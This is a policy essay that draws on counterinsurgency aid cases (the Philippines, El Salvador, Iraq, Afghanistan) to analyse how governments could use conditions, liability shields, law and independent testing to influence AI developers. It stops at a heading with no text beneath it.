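President Elpidio Quirino of the Philippines tried several ways around such conditions. As Ladwig tells it, by 1949 communist-led guerrillas known as the Huks were gaining ground and Quirino badly needed American weapons. The Americans wanted him to move the Philippine Constabulary from the Interior Ministry to the armed forces. The Constabulary was a paramilitary police force that had burned villages and helped rig that year's election. Quirino agreed to reorganise it and then delayed. When that didn't bring the aid, he reorganised part of it but left the ministry in operational control. The Americans still withheld the aid. In July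 1950 he finally merged the Constabulary into the armed forces, and a major shipment of military supplies arrived the next day.

If the Americans had asked only for "police reform", Quirino could have claimed success after his first promise or his second half-measure. They also dealt with one reform at a time and tied a separate instalment of aid to each. They made further increases in military aid depend on his appointing Ramon Magsaysay, a respected congressman, as defence secretary. They refused to give economic aid in return for promises, even though Quirino's government was desperately short of money, and provided $50 million in April 1951 after it had balanced its budget and passed a minimum wage law.

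This did not make Quirino's party like the reforms. After losing the Senate elections of 1951, it tried to separate the Constabulary from the armed forces again, and the Americans had to threaten another cut in aid. In El Salvador, too, reform stopped when the conditions ended. Conditions can make a client carry out a reform that it would prefer to undo, so the patron may need to keep them in place for as long as the client has that preference.

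American aid to Pakistan had weaker conditions. The United States wanted Pakistan to act against Taliban sanctuaries and stop helping militant groups. In his interview with Good Authority, Ladwig said that in 2009 only about 10 per cent of military aid depended on compliance, which was too little to matter. In 2011 Congress extended conditions to all aid except humanitarian aid, but wrote them so broadly that anyone could claim Pakistan was making progress. The Obama administration also invoked national security to avoid suspending the aid.

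According to Fair, Ladwig's book also advises patrons to make only realistic demands, expect tense relations, prepare for opposition on their own side and cultivate reformers within the client government. Rehman (2018), in another review of the book, titled *The Forgotten Front*, stresses that conditions need to survive elections and rivalry between government agencies. This requirement is hard to meet, and a client that expects a friendlier administration next year has a good reason to delay.

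These rules apply fairly directly to AI. "Take security seriously" would be a bad condition because nobody could say when a developer had broken it. A better one might require the developer to give an external evaluator (a body outside the company that tests its models) access to each new model at least 30 days before release. The dates would be easy to check but the quality of the access would not, so a developer could imitate Quirino's half-measure by letting the evaluator in on time but giving it too little to work with.

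### Why more aid can buy less influence

Ladwig quotes the diplomat George Kennan's observation that people who receive favours for long enough come to see them as rights. Once a client expects its aid, another payment gives it little reason to do anything new, but withholding the aid will feel like a punishment. Ladwig also draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, to argue that states are more likely to respond to the threat of losing something than to the promise of gaining something equally valuable.

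He also borrows an account of bargaining from the alliance scholar Glenn Snyder, in which a party is in a stronger position if it depends less on the alliance, is less committed to it, and cares more about the issue in dispute. This helps explain how a weak client can resist a powerful patron. The client needs the aid, but the patron is in the commitment trap, and the reform matters more to the people whose jobs it threatens than to anyone in Washington. The political scientist Samuel Huntington suggested that a patron loses influence as the client comes to see it as more committed.

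A simple inequality can illustrate the logic. It is a teaching device that leaves a lot out, and its numbers are invented. The client reforms when

q × p × A > c

where q is the chance that the patron notices a refusal, p is the chance that it then withholds its support, A is what that support is worth to the client, and c is what the reform would cost the client. The left side is the loss that the client can expect if it refuses. Under pure inducement p is zero, so the expected loss is zero too, and the client makes only those reforms that it wanted anyway.

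Suppose the reform costs the client 30.

| Situation | A | q | p | q × p × A | Does the client reform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 20 | No |
| Twice the aid, deeper commitment | 200 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 16 | No |
| Perfect monitoring | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 25 | No |
| A smaller threat that the patron will carry out | 40 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 30.4 | Yes |

Initially, the client expects to lose only 20 by refusing, so it refuses. A frustrated patron might double its aid to 200, but the larger programme commits the patron more deeply and makes withdrawal more embarrassing. If p drops to 0.1 as a result, the expected loss falls to 16, and the patron has paid twice as much for less leverage. The outcome depends on how far p falls. If it drops only to 0.2, the expected loss rises to 32 and the client reforms.

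Better monitoring doesn't solve the problem here either. Even if the patron noticed every refusal, the expected loss would be 25, because the client would still doubt that any consequence would follow.

The last row reflects an argument that Ladwig takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A client may not believe a threat to end an aid programme, because ending it would badly hurt the patron. A threat to make a small cut for each small breach is easier to believe, and if the client doubts it, the patron can prove it by making a cut, with little harm to itself. Ladwig cites some support from development lending. In the late 1990s the World Bank evaluated loans to African countries that it had paid in instalments, each after a reform. It found that paying this way improved policy in the recipient countries and reduced the pressure on the bank to pay when they had not met its conditions.

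A must be the value of what the client couldn't get elsewhere. The Philippines had no other patron in 1950, but the United States worried that pressure on Pakistan would push it towards China. Selber saw the same problem on a smaller scale in Afghanistan. In Kunduz province in 2012, almost half a dozen countries were dealing with the provincial government. Afghans told him that if relations with one soured, they would ask the others until one agreed.

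The inequality also leaves out pride, anger and principle. Some clients will accept greater losses than a reform would have caused them rather than give in to a threat. The patron can reduce this problem by making its threats in private. Bush's mission to El Salvador was secret, and in the Philippines the Americans publicly praised Quirino for the fair election of 1951 while privately warning him about the Constabulary.

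### What governments could withhold from developers

Contracts are the most obvious thing for a government to withhold from an AI developer, but they are usually too small to matter much. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million. Even if the government had paid it all in one year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company taking in $10 billion a year and 0.4 per cent for one taking in $50 billion. Contracts may matter more to a smaller developer, or to one that wants the government's endorsement to win other customers.

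In the dispute of early 2026, Anthropic openly refused the Pentagon's demand, so the government was certain to notice. The government then carried out its threat. Both q and p were therefore high, yet the company did not comply. It most likely valued its limits on military use more than the business it stood to lose, though it may also have underestimated p beforehand.

Access to computer chips is worth far more. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that building the most advanced AI requires the most advanced chips. Chips are also physical and extremely difficult to make, so they are easier for governments to track than software. In the inequality, A is enormous and q could be high.

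The difficulty is p, because a government that wants its companies to lead the world is in the commitment trap. Export controls don't help much, because they protect all domestic developers from foreign competitors, and a government can't withdraw that protection from just one company. The controls are also weakly enforced. Ball notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency responsible, is underfunded and relies on outdated computer systems, even though both parties support its work.

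Schelling's advice about small threats may be useful here. No government is likely to shut down a leading developer's data centres over a late safety report, but it might delay the permit for a new data centre until the report arrives. The delay would hurt the developer without ruining it, and the government could repeat the penalty.

Market access raises a similar problem. A government that bars a developer from selling to its citizens also deprives them of the product. It could make the threat more believable by blocking a single new model while leaving existing ones on sale. Market size also matters, since a developer might leave a small country. Several countries could impose the same condition together, which would raise A considerably. But they would all have to keep to it, and Selber's experience in Kunduz suggests that a client can easily exploit differences within a coalition.

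### A liability shield in return for certification

Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, proposes that governments protect AI developers from tort lawsuits when customers use their models to commit fraud or cyberattacks, provided the developers meet a higher standard of care. Governments don't yet give developers this form of support.

The scheme would need a law. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers and would oversee those bodies. A developer could choose to join, and a private body would check that it met the standard. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability when its customers misused its models. Other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply.

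Ball lists safeguards that such a system could encourage:

- research on keeping models under control, and its use in practice
- defences against users who try to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions
- monitoring for illegal requests
- government testing for national security risks before release
- publication of test results and of how the developer manages risk

The certificate would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball prefers this to rules for particular models because developers change their models constantly, and a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will later cover many ordinary ones.

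An article in War on the Rocks describes a typology that sorts conditions on security aid by whether a partner must meet them before support begins or later, and by whether they reward or punish. By the article's account, the United States has nearly always used punishments, imposed after support had begun. Ball's shield would be a reward that the developer had to earn first. This should make the shield easier to introduce, since the government wouldn't have to take anything away from a company.

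The developer also has to be able to lose the protection. If it lasts only as long as the certificate, a developer that lets its standards slip will face lawsuits again. The scheme would then meet most of Ladwig's requirements. It would link a specific benefit to a specific standard, and the developer would get the benefit only after doing the work. It would also be open to every developer, so the government wouldn't need to negotiate with each one.

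The shield's most basic weakness is that it is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents. If a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $50 million a year and meeting the standard costs $30 million, it will join. If courts then decide that customers alone are responsible for misuse, the expected cost of claims might fall to $5 million, and the developer would have no financial reason to stay. Anyone who wants the shield to give the government leverage should therefore also want developers to face serious liability without it.

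The shield also removes an incentive to prevent misuse, because victims can no longer sue the developer. Certification would have to produce more care than the threat of lawsuits did. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, analyses the same moral hazard in insurance, where coverage reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the hazard. The comparison suggests a shield with weak certification would be worse than no shield. Victims would also lose the chance to recover money from the developer, and the person who misused the model may have very little.

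Another difficulty is that a developer may be what Trout calls *judgment-proof*, meaning it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. A developer worth $100 billion that enabled $1 trillion of damage could lose at most a tenth of that sum. It would therefore undervalue protection against the worst outcomes, which are the ones a safety advocate cares about most. It would value that protection even less if it expected the government to bail it out.

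Competition between private certifiers could help or hurt. Ball wants several certifiers so that they can try different methods, and he argues they would adopt new technology faster than a government agency and find funding more easily. But a developer might choose the most lenient one, much as the Afghans in Kunduz went from one patron to the next. Ball anticipates this race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. The record of insurance suggests these safeguards would need to be strong. Trout notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and even encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information.

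Ball also worries that government regulators would come to defer to companies that know more than they do. Private certifiers would start with the same disadvantage. They might be better than regulators at hiring experts, but they would have a stronger reason to defer if developers paid their fees.

Finally, the certifier has to be willing to withdraw the certificate. Doing so could expose a leading developer to many lawsuits, so a certifier might hesitate over anything less than a scandal. The government could make smaller penalties possible by dividing the protection from lawsuits into parts. For example, a developer that failed to monitor for fraud could lose its protection against fraud claims and keep the rest.

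An insurer may find it easier to be strict, because it pays when its customers have accidents. It can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks it would be best for the law to require the major developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

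With only one insurer, a developer couldn't shop around for easier terms. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to want strict conditions for its rivals. But the developers would own the insurer that was supposed to discipline them, and they might prefer to be lenient with one another. Trout does not expect such an insurer to form on its own, so the government would still have to pass the law.

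## The case for being able to act without the partner

Conditions work only if the patron is prepared to withhold support, and a patron that can't do the job without the client is usually reluctant to withhold it. Barbara Elias, a political scientist at Bowdoin College, has studied how this dependence affects what clients do. In *Local Partners Are Not Proxies*, an essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, she argues that research on these partnerships focuses too much on money. A client needs its patron's money, supplies and training, but it can bargain with what the patron needs from it, which includes local knowledge, legitimacy and willingness to act. In Iraq, for example, the United States needed Iraqi politicians to pass laws, however much it spent.

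Elias adds that threats to cut aid are harder to believe when the patron has no replacement for the client. This suggests that a patron could also gain leverage without changing its aid, by becoming able to do the work itself and so needing the client less.

### 460 requests in five wars

Elias's book *Why Allies Rebel* (2020) covers nine wars in which a foreign power sent large forces to help a government fight insurgents. For five of them, she read thousands of American, Indian and Soviet government documents (chapter *Methodology*). She found 460 specific requests from patrons to their clients and recorded whether the client complied with each. For the other four wars, including Cuba's in Angola and Egypt's in Yemen, she relied on histories and outside observers, so the 460 requests come only from the first five.

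| War | Years of the requests | Requests | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Vietnam | 1964–1973 | 105 | Compliance rose sharply after the Tet Offensive |
| United States in Iraq | 2004–2010 | 106 | Washington dealt with two local governments, in Baghdad and Erbil |
| United States in Afghanistan | 2001–2011 | 148 | An unusual pattern of free-riding |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan | 1978–1980 | 21 | Moscow then took over the Afghan state |
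| India in Sri Lanka | Late 1980s | 80 | A fairly strong client that could resist its patron |

(The Indian figure is what remains of the 460 after subtracting the other four.)

Clients complied fully with about a third of the requests, partly with another third, and not at all with the rest. In the book's *Conclusion*, Elias describes these proportions as consistent across the wars. Despite its very different political system, the Soviet Union got much the same response from Kabul before 1980 as the United States did two decades later, according to *The USSR in Afghanistan* (2020), another chapter of the book.

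Elias takes this as evidence that the structure of these partnerships matters more than individual leaders' personalities. That is plausible, but patrons also choose what to ask for. If officials stop making requests they expect the client to refuse, and add new ones when the client cooperates, compliance could look similar in very different partnerships.

Elias (2020), in *Why Local Allies Defy or Comply with Requests from Intervening Allies*, explains compliance with four variables:

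- whether the client has the capacity to do what the patron asks
- whether the two sides' interests match on that particular request
- how far the patron depends on the client to carry it out
- whether the insurgents pose an acute threat

A frustrated patron can easily overlook that a client may be unable to comply. A ministry with no trained accountants can't produce clean accounts, even if its minister wants them and the patron makes threats.

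The clearest example of the fourth comes from South Vietnam, where communist forces attacked cities across the country in the Tet Offensive early in 1968. Elias reports in *The USA in Vietnam* (2020) that South Vietnamese compliance with American requests then increased sharply, and she suggests that a frightening enemy can motivate a client to cooperate. This probably depends on the request, though. In El Salvador, the army's abuses increased around the guerrilla offensive of 1989, although the United States wanted them to stop. A threatened government may accept advice on raising troops more readily than advice on restraining them.

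A serious accident might have a similar effect on AI developers, especially if it made customers afraid to use their products. But day to day, most developers are threatened by rivals with better models, which gives them a reason to resist safeguards that cause delay. A rival developer threatens the client but not necessarily the patron, whereas the enemy in South Vietnam threatened both the client and the patron's goals.

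Elias also found that compliance had little effect on who won. Patrons did not always give good advice, and a client strong enough to fight insurgents well, such as Sri Lanka, was also strong enough to ignore its patron. This is consistent with Ucko's warning that obedience is a poor measure of success. A patron can therefore use Elias's study to learn how to get its way, but not to decide whether it should.

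### How interests and dependence interact

Elias argues that when the patron needs the client, the client complies with requests it agrees with and refuses the others, but that this pattern reverses when the patron could do the job alone.

| | Interests match | Interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **The patron could act alone** | The client tends to free-ride, leaving the work to the patron | The client tends to cooperate, so that the patron doesn't go around it |
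| **The patron needs the client** | The client tends to comply, because otherwise nobody will do it | The client tends to refuse |

Elias states both results in the top row directly in *The Critical Ally*, the dissertation that preceded the book. In a short published note on the book, Spatafora at one point reverses the top left cell, writing that cooperation is more likely when interests match and the patron is independent. This is probably a slip, because an earlier sentence in the note agrees with Elias.

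An example shows why the pattern reverses. Suppose both sides want a road worth 20 to the client, which the client could build for 5. If the patron will build the road anyway, the client gets 20 by waiting and only 15 by building it, so it waits. If the patron can't build the road, the client gets nothing by waiting, so it builds.

Suppose the patron wants a reform that the client dislikes. The client would be 30 units worse off if it carried out the reform itself, and 45 units worse off if the patron did it alone, because the client would lose any say over the details and would look powerless. The client is therefore 15 units better off cooperating if the patron can act alone, but if the patron can't, the client can avoid the whole loss by refusing.

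In that last situation the patron can still withhold aid. The case of Quirino's Constabulary belongs in the bottom right cell, because he disliked the reform and the Americans needed him to order it, yet he gave in when they withheld the weapons. Elias's four variables do not include whether the patron attached conditions to its support, so her findings are compatible with Ladwig's. She describes how clients tend to respond given their interests and the patron's dependence on them, and he describes one way a patron can change that response.

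The evidence on free-riding is reasonably good. Elias (2017), in *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, examined 144 American requests to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan and found that the allies free-rode on 45 per cent of them. They were more likely to do so when the patron couldn't exclude them from the benefit. For example, a patron can restrict a new radio network to the units that help run it, but can't easily exclude a client from the benefits of a safer countryside.

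It is less clear how far the top left cell applies outside Afghanistan. In *The USA in Afghanistan* (2020), Elias describes the free-riding there as an unusual pattern that she did not observe in the other wars, and Afghanistan accounts for almost a third of all the requests she studied. But her essay on proxies presents the link between shared interests and free-riding as a general finding. It seems safest to treat the link as a tendency that was strongest in Afghanistan. A review of *Why Allies Rebel* in the International Affairs Review notes that Elias claims only general trends and accepts that local pressures can change how important a request seems to the client.

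Elias doesn't conclude that patrons should do everything themselves. *Coercing an Ally* (Porter, 2019), an article based on an interview with her, reports that she wants patrons to be less ambitious, accept their allies' limits and concentrate on shared interests. She thinks Cuba did this better in Angola than the United States did in its wars, partly because Cuba had fewer resources and was less inclined to remake the state in its own image.

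The Soviet Union went to the other extreme in Afghanistan. After taking over the state in 1980, it largely stopped asking its Afghan partners for new reforms and used its own agents inside the government to get what it wanted done. This solved the problem of getting Afghan leaders to agree, but it didn't win the war, and the Soviet army left in 1989. The ability to bypass a client can therefore be more useful as a threat than as a way of governing.

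### AI developers in the grid

Testing AI models for knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon belongs in the top left cell. Neither governments nor developers want such a weapon, and a government with classified expertise can test a released model itself. Elias's account predicts that developers will then leave some of the testing to the government. This fits only partly, because a developer would take most of the blame if its product helped a terrorist, and so has its own reason to test. A government institute could further discourage developers from relying on it by refusing to test a model until the developer had shared its own test results. This would exclude free-riders from the benefit, which is the condition that mattered in Elias's 2017 article.

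The best example for the top right cell is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The code is voluntary, but the law behind it applies to developers whether they sign or not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Most developers chose to cooperate with rules they might have preferred to avoid, as Elias would predict. But signing is much easier than complying, so this is weak evidence about what the developers will do when a rule delays a product.

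The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a counterexample to the prediction. The Pentagon could buy models from other developers, and the two sides' interests conflicted, so the prediction implies that Anthropic would cooperate to avoid being bypassed. Anthropic refused, probably because being bypassed threatens a company with many other customers much less than it threatens a client state.

Protecting a model from theft fits well in the bottom left cell. Only the developer can secure its own computers, and it doesn't want criminals or competitors to steal its most valuable property. The interests match less closely when the thief is a foreign intelligence service. Stopping one might cost more than the model is worth to the developer, even if the theft would be very dangerous for everyone else. That level of security belongs in the bottom right cell.

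An advocacy group that wants a developer to stop training a powerful model needs the developer's consent, and a developer that stopped would fall behind its rivals. Both conditions applied to a pause from the start. Elias's grid predicts that a partner in this position won't comply, and Anthropic removed its pause commitment. The example fits advocates and funders better than governments, since a government could make the pause compulsory.

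To "act alone" can mean either to do the partner's job or to block the partner. In the wars, a patron could sometimes do the client's job, such as guarding a road with its own soldiers. A government acting alone can mostly only block a developer, for example by forbidding it to sell a model. It can't make the model safer, because it has neither the model nor most of the people who understand it.

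### Binding law

The European Union now has the broadest powers of this kind. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

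The Commission doesn't need a developer's consent for any of this, and it can fine a developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model. These fines reduce but don't eliminate the problem of hidden action. The Act also applies mainly to models that developers put on the European market, so a company could keep using a new model internally while it argued with the Commission about releasing it.

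The law makes A large in the last section's inequality, but p still depends on whether officials would resist pressure to settle from European businesses that use the product.

American states have narrower laws. California's SB-53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety policy. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

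That sum is 0.002 per cent of revenue for the same $50 billion company, so the fine alone would rarely change a decision about a major product. SB-53's more important feature may be that it turns a developer's own policy into a legal obligation. But the state cannot require the developer to keep an old safeguard. The developer can change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

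New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states could lose these powers if Congress passes a federal law that overrides them.

### Testing without the developer's help

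A government also needs people who can judge a model. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute that signed the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both employ technical staff who test advanced models, so their governments can get advice from people other than the developers.

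How independently they can work depends on the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with enough computing power can then run it. In 2025 the American centre downloaded the weights of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested the models on its own systems and published the results, all without DeepSeek's help.

Most leading American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights. An institute can test a closed model after release as a customer would, but the developer's filters may block the most dangerous questions, so the testers learn more about the filters than about the model. To test the model without those filters, or before its release, they need the developer to give them access. The British institute has no legal power to demand this access, and the American one began with agreements that developers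 were free to decline.

So these institutes are least independent before a developer releases a powerful closed model, when their findings would be most useful. They still give a government some of the knowledge it lacks. An official who has tested ten earlier models is better able to notice what a developer's report on the eleventh leaves out. This expertise also makes a legal power to demand access worth having, because a regulator who doesn't know what to test can do little with access.

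### When weak rules backfire

One risk of acting alone through law is that a weak rule may make a product less safe than no rule would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen, using a mathematical model of two companies. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue from the finished product.

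In the simplest version, safety is a single number. If the developer brings it to u and the specialist raises it to a final level t, their profits are:

Developer: δ × r × t − a × u²

Specialist: (1 − δ) × r × t − b × (t − u)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and a and b set the cost of safety work for each company. The squares make each further improvement cost more than the one before. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company, and by assumption both comply. If either company would lose money, it withdraws and neither earns anything.

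Suppose r, a and b all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The formulas then give these results for floors on the specialist alone:

| Floor on the specialist | Added by the developer | Added by the specialist | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

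A floor of 0.30 is too low to change anything. At 0.40, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the specialist must reach the floor regardless. The less safe product brings in less revenue, but the developer saves more than it loses, and its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The specialist does more work for a profit of only 0.04. Final safety drops to 0.40, even though both companies have obeyed the law.

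With these numbers, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire. A floor above 0.50 can't backfire in this way, because it requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it. At 0.60, the developer has to contribute a little, since the specialist would otherwise lose money and pull out. If the floor is above 2, the product is unprofitable under any division of the work that the companies would accept, so they abandon it.

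Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model there is always some weak floor on the specialist that backfires, as long as each company gets part of the revenue. The range of such floors widens as the developer's share grows. The developer acts much like the free-rider in Elias's top left cell, because it wants a safe product but can leave the work to someone else.

The remedy in the model is to regulate both companies. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles from 0.50 to 1, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this with a promise alone, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it had agreed. Regulation makes the promise believable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies ask for it.

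They found similar effects in a more complicated version that includes performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, setting a floor only for the specialists made two of the three products less safe. Adding a floor for the developer prevented this without reducing performance.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI policy. It assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is less likely when the harm would fall on strangers. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that every company obeys, so it has no hidden action. And in the model, the specialist can make up for anything the developer neglects. A hospital software company might correct an AI model's bad medical advice, but it couldn't stop a foreign government from stealing that model from the developer's computers.

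The result is therefore a good argument against regulating only the companies that use AI, but a much weaker one against the laws described above. The European Act and SB-53 both put duties on the developers of the most capable models, so these developers can't leave all their safety work to their customers. Weak rules for developers may achieve very little, as California's small fines suggest, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to make models less safe.

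## The case that such partnerships become empty and should be left

A patron that has little leverage and can't act alone may keep a partnership going because it has nothing better. Some critics think this does harm because such partnerships suffer from *hollowing out*, in which the meetings, policies and reports continue but no longer change the client's decisions. The patron then wastes its money, and people who read the reports believe that somebody is dealing with the problem.

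In Iraq and Afghanistan, hollowing out went roughly like this:

1. The patron counted what it supplied, such as weapons and training, because it couldn't easily measure how well the army would fight.
2. The client reformed on paper. Its rolls included ghost soldiers, and its charts showed a proper chain of command while commanders took their orders from patronage networks.
3. Both sides reported progress, which helped the patron's officials justify the programme and helped the client keep its aid.
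4. An enemy attacked, and the army turned out to be much weaker than the reports had suggested.

### Mosul, 2014

Between 2003 and 2011 the United States spent more than $25 billion on Iraq's security forces and assigned tens of thousands of people to train and advise them. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State attacked Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, with what Metz describes as a few hundred fighters in pickup trucks. American government experts estimated that the Iraqi army outnumbered them more than ten to one, Parker and Ryan reported for Reuters. Many soldiers later said their positions had collapsed without a shot, according to War on the Rocks. The Los Angeles Times article *Why Iraqi army can't fight, despite $25 billion in U.S. aid, training* (2014) describes thousands of soldiers and police officers taking off their uniforms and fleeing.

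The Iraqi army had been shrinking for years, and many brigades were operating with about 2,000 soldiers instead of 4,000. Knights (2014), in *Bringing Iraq's 'Ghost' Forces Back to Life*, estimates that 25 of Iraq's 100 brigades disintegrated in June 2014, including both army divisions based in the province around Mosul.

American advisers had known about the ghost soldiers since at least 2009, and so had Iraqi generals and cabinet members. The army coped partly by enrolling up to 125 per cent of a unit's intended strength, so a brigade that needed 4,000 soldiers could enrol 5,000 and still have enough if a fifth stayed away. This worked while absenteeism was moderate, but did nothing to stop the absenteeism. In December 2014 Iraq's prime minister announced that a partial survey had found more than 50,000 ghost soldiers.

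The United States had also warned Iraq about maintenance and logistics. A former senior American officer told Parker and Ryan that Iraqi leaders had ignored advice to invest in them, and that "this would be their Achilles' heel".

Metz writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that few advisers were surprised by the fall of Mosul. When they couldn't persuade their counterparts to deal with corruption, they looked for smaller victories, such as an agreement to discipline soldiers who smoked on duty or didn't wear their helmets, and recorded these as successes. Higher up, the US Army reported how many soldiers it had trained and how many rifles it had distributed, and these figures helped it keep civilian officials from interfering.

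Iraq's forces had also failed before Mosul, so there was more than a year's warning that the army was unreliable. They suffered a local collapse around Kirkuk in April 2013, and Islamic State took Fallujah that December.

However, American troops had left Iraq in 2011, and Knights dates the decline to 2009, when American money and mentoring began to shrink. The advisers may have been holding the army together even though they couldn't reform it. The partnership had failed to build an army that could manage without them, but that doesn't show it was useless while it lasted.

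### Kabul, 2021

The Afghan collapse was larger. According to VOA, the Taliban took almost the whole country in 11 days, and the Afghan force of 300,000 offered no significant resistance. The United States had allocated nearly $90 billion to that force since 2002 and given it more than 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles.

Those figures come from *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office that audited American spending there. The report is especially useful on how the American military measured progress.

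Until 2010 the military rated Afghan units only on inputs and outputs, which hid poor leadership and corruption. The ratings also gave units a reason not to improve, because a better score meant losing coalition support. The military then adopted a new system and changed its ratings four times in about three years. By October 2010 the lowest rating had changed from "ineffective" to "established", which made even the worst units sound successful. By August 2011 the highest was "independent with advisors", although the goal was an army that needed no advisers. SIGAR concluded that the military had used its rating systems to create "the illusion of progress".

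The United States tried to deal with corruption, partly by running the processes most vulnerable to it. This left Afghans with less responsibility for their own supplies and missions. American contractors also built a payroll system to track personnel, but its controls didn't stop people from adding soldiers who didn't exist.

The Defense Department said the report contained "important insights" but disputed some of its conclusions. Both the Defense and State Departments had earlier refused to let SIGAR interview their staff, so the report relies heavily on former officials and documents SIGAR already had.

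SIGAR attributes the collapse partly to hollowing out, but its 2022 interim report called the decision by two presidents to withdraw American troops and contractors the single most important factor. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, then limited them after signing an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020. From May 2021, it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft on site. Afghan soldiers had also relied on the Americans to make the Afghan government pay them.

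An army that fights adequately with help but fails without it is dependent, which isn't quite the same as hollow. Afghanistan's army was partly dependent and partly hollow. Its special forces did much better than the rest. American special forces trained them for 16 weeks and then mentored them in the field, and by the end of 2013 the Afghan units could operate almost completely independently. A patron should therefore judge the parts of a partnership separately, because one may be working while another exists mainly on paper.

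### Why small missions achieve little

After Iraq and Afghanistan, many American officials hoped to get similar results from much smaller missions. *Stubborn Elites, Limited Reforms, Violence, and Success in Counterinsurgency Warfare* notes that El Salvador was an appealing model because the United States had not sent tens of thousands of troops there. Biddle and colleagues argue that small missions usually bring small gains, because a patron that saves money by sending fewer people sees less of what its client does.

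Biddle describes how a government that fears a coup may protect itself in ways its patron may fail to see. It may buy off its officers, involve them in crimes so that their fates are tied to its own, or deliberately keep the army weak. Such a government welcomes aid as another benefit to share among loyal officers, and may treat a place on a training course as a reward.

A handful of monitors would struggle to detect this, partly because money is interchangeable. Suppose the United States pays $100 million for training that the government would otherwise have bought itself. The government can give its own $100 million to political allies. An auditor would find that every American dollar was spent on training, yet the army would be no better trained than it would have been without the aid.

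Conditions can help, but Biddle thinks that making a threat to leave more believable tends to weaken the promise to stay, and vice versa. A promise to stay whatever happens recreates the commitment trap, while a threat to leave may make the client doubt that the patron will protect it from the dangers of reform, such as a coup.

Biddle and colleagues judge missions by how much the army's skill improved, since a skilled army can still lose to a stronger one. They found modest improvement in El Salvador and much more in South Korea. They also report that more corrupt countries tend to receive more American military aid, but the correlation is weak (0.14 in size, where 1 would be perfect) and could be due to chance. Their comparison of cases is better evidence for their argument.

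It doesn't follow that a patron should always leave. Biddle accepts that even badly used aid can be better than none. He and his colleagues recommend avoiding wars on behalf of the worst governments where possible, which is advice about whom to help in the first place.

A small government institute that tests AI models also has few people and sees only part of what a developer does. Money is just as interchangeable here, so a funder could pay for safety research and receive perfect accounts of that spending while the developer moved its own safety budget to product development. A patron can't simply pay for good results either, because a year without a catastrophe may mean that the safeguards worked or that nothing tested them.

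Biddle points out, however, that courts can enforce a commercial contract, while no court could make Baghdad keep a promise to Washington. A government that writes a safeguard into a contract with a developer therefore has a remedy that it lacks under a voluntary commitment.

### The argument for leaving AI developers

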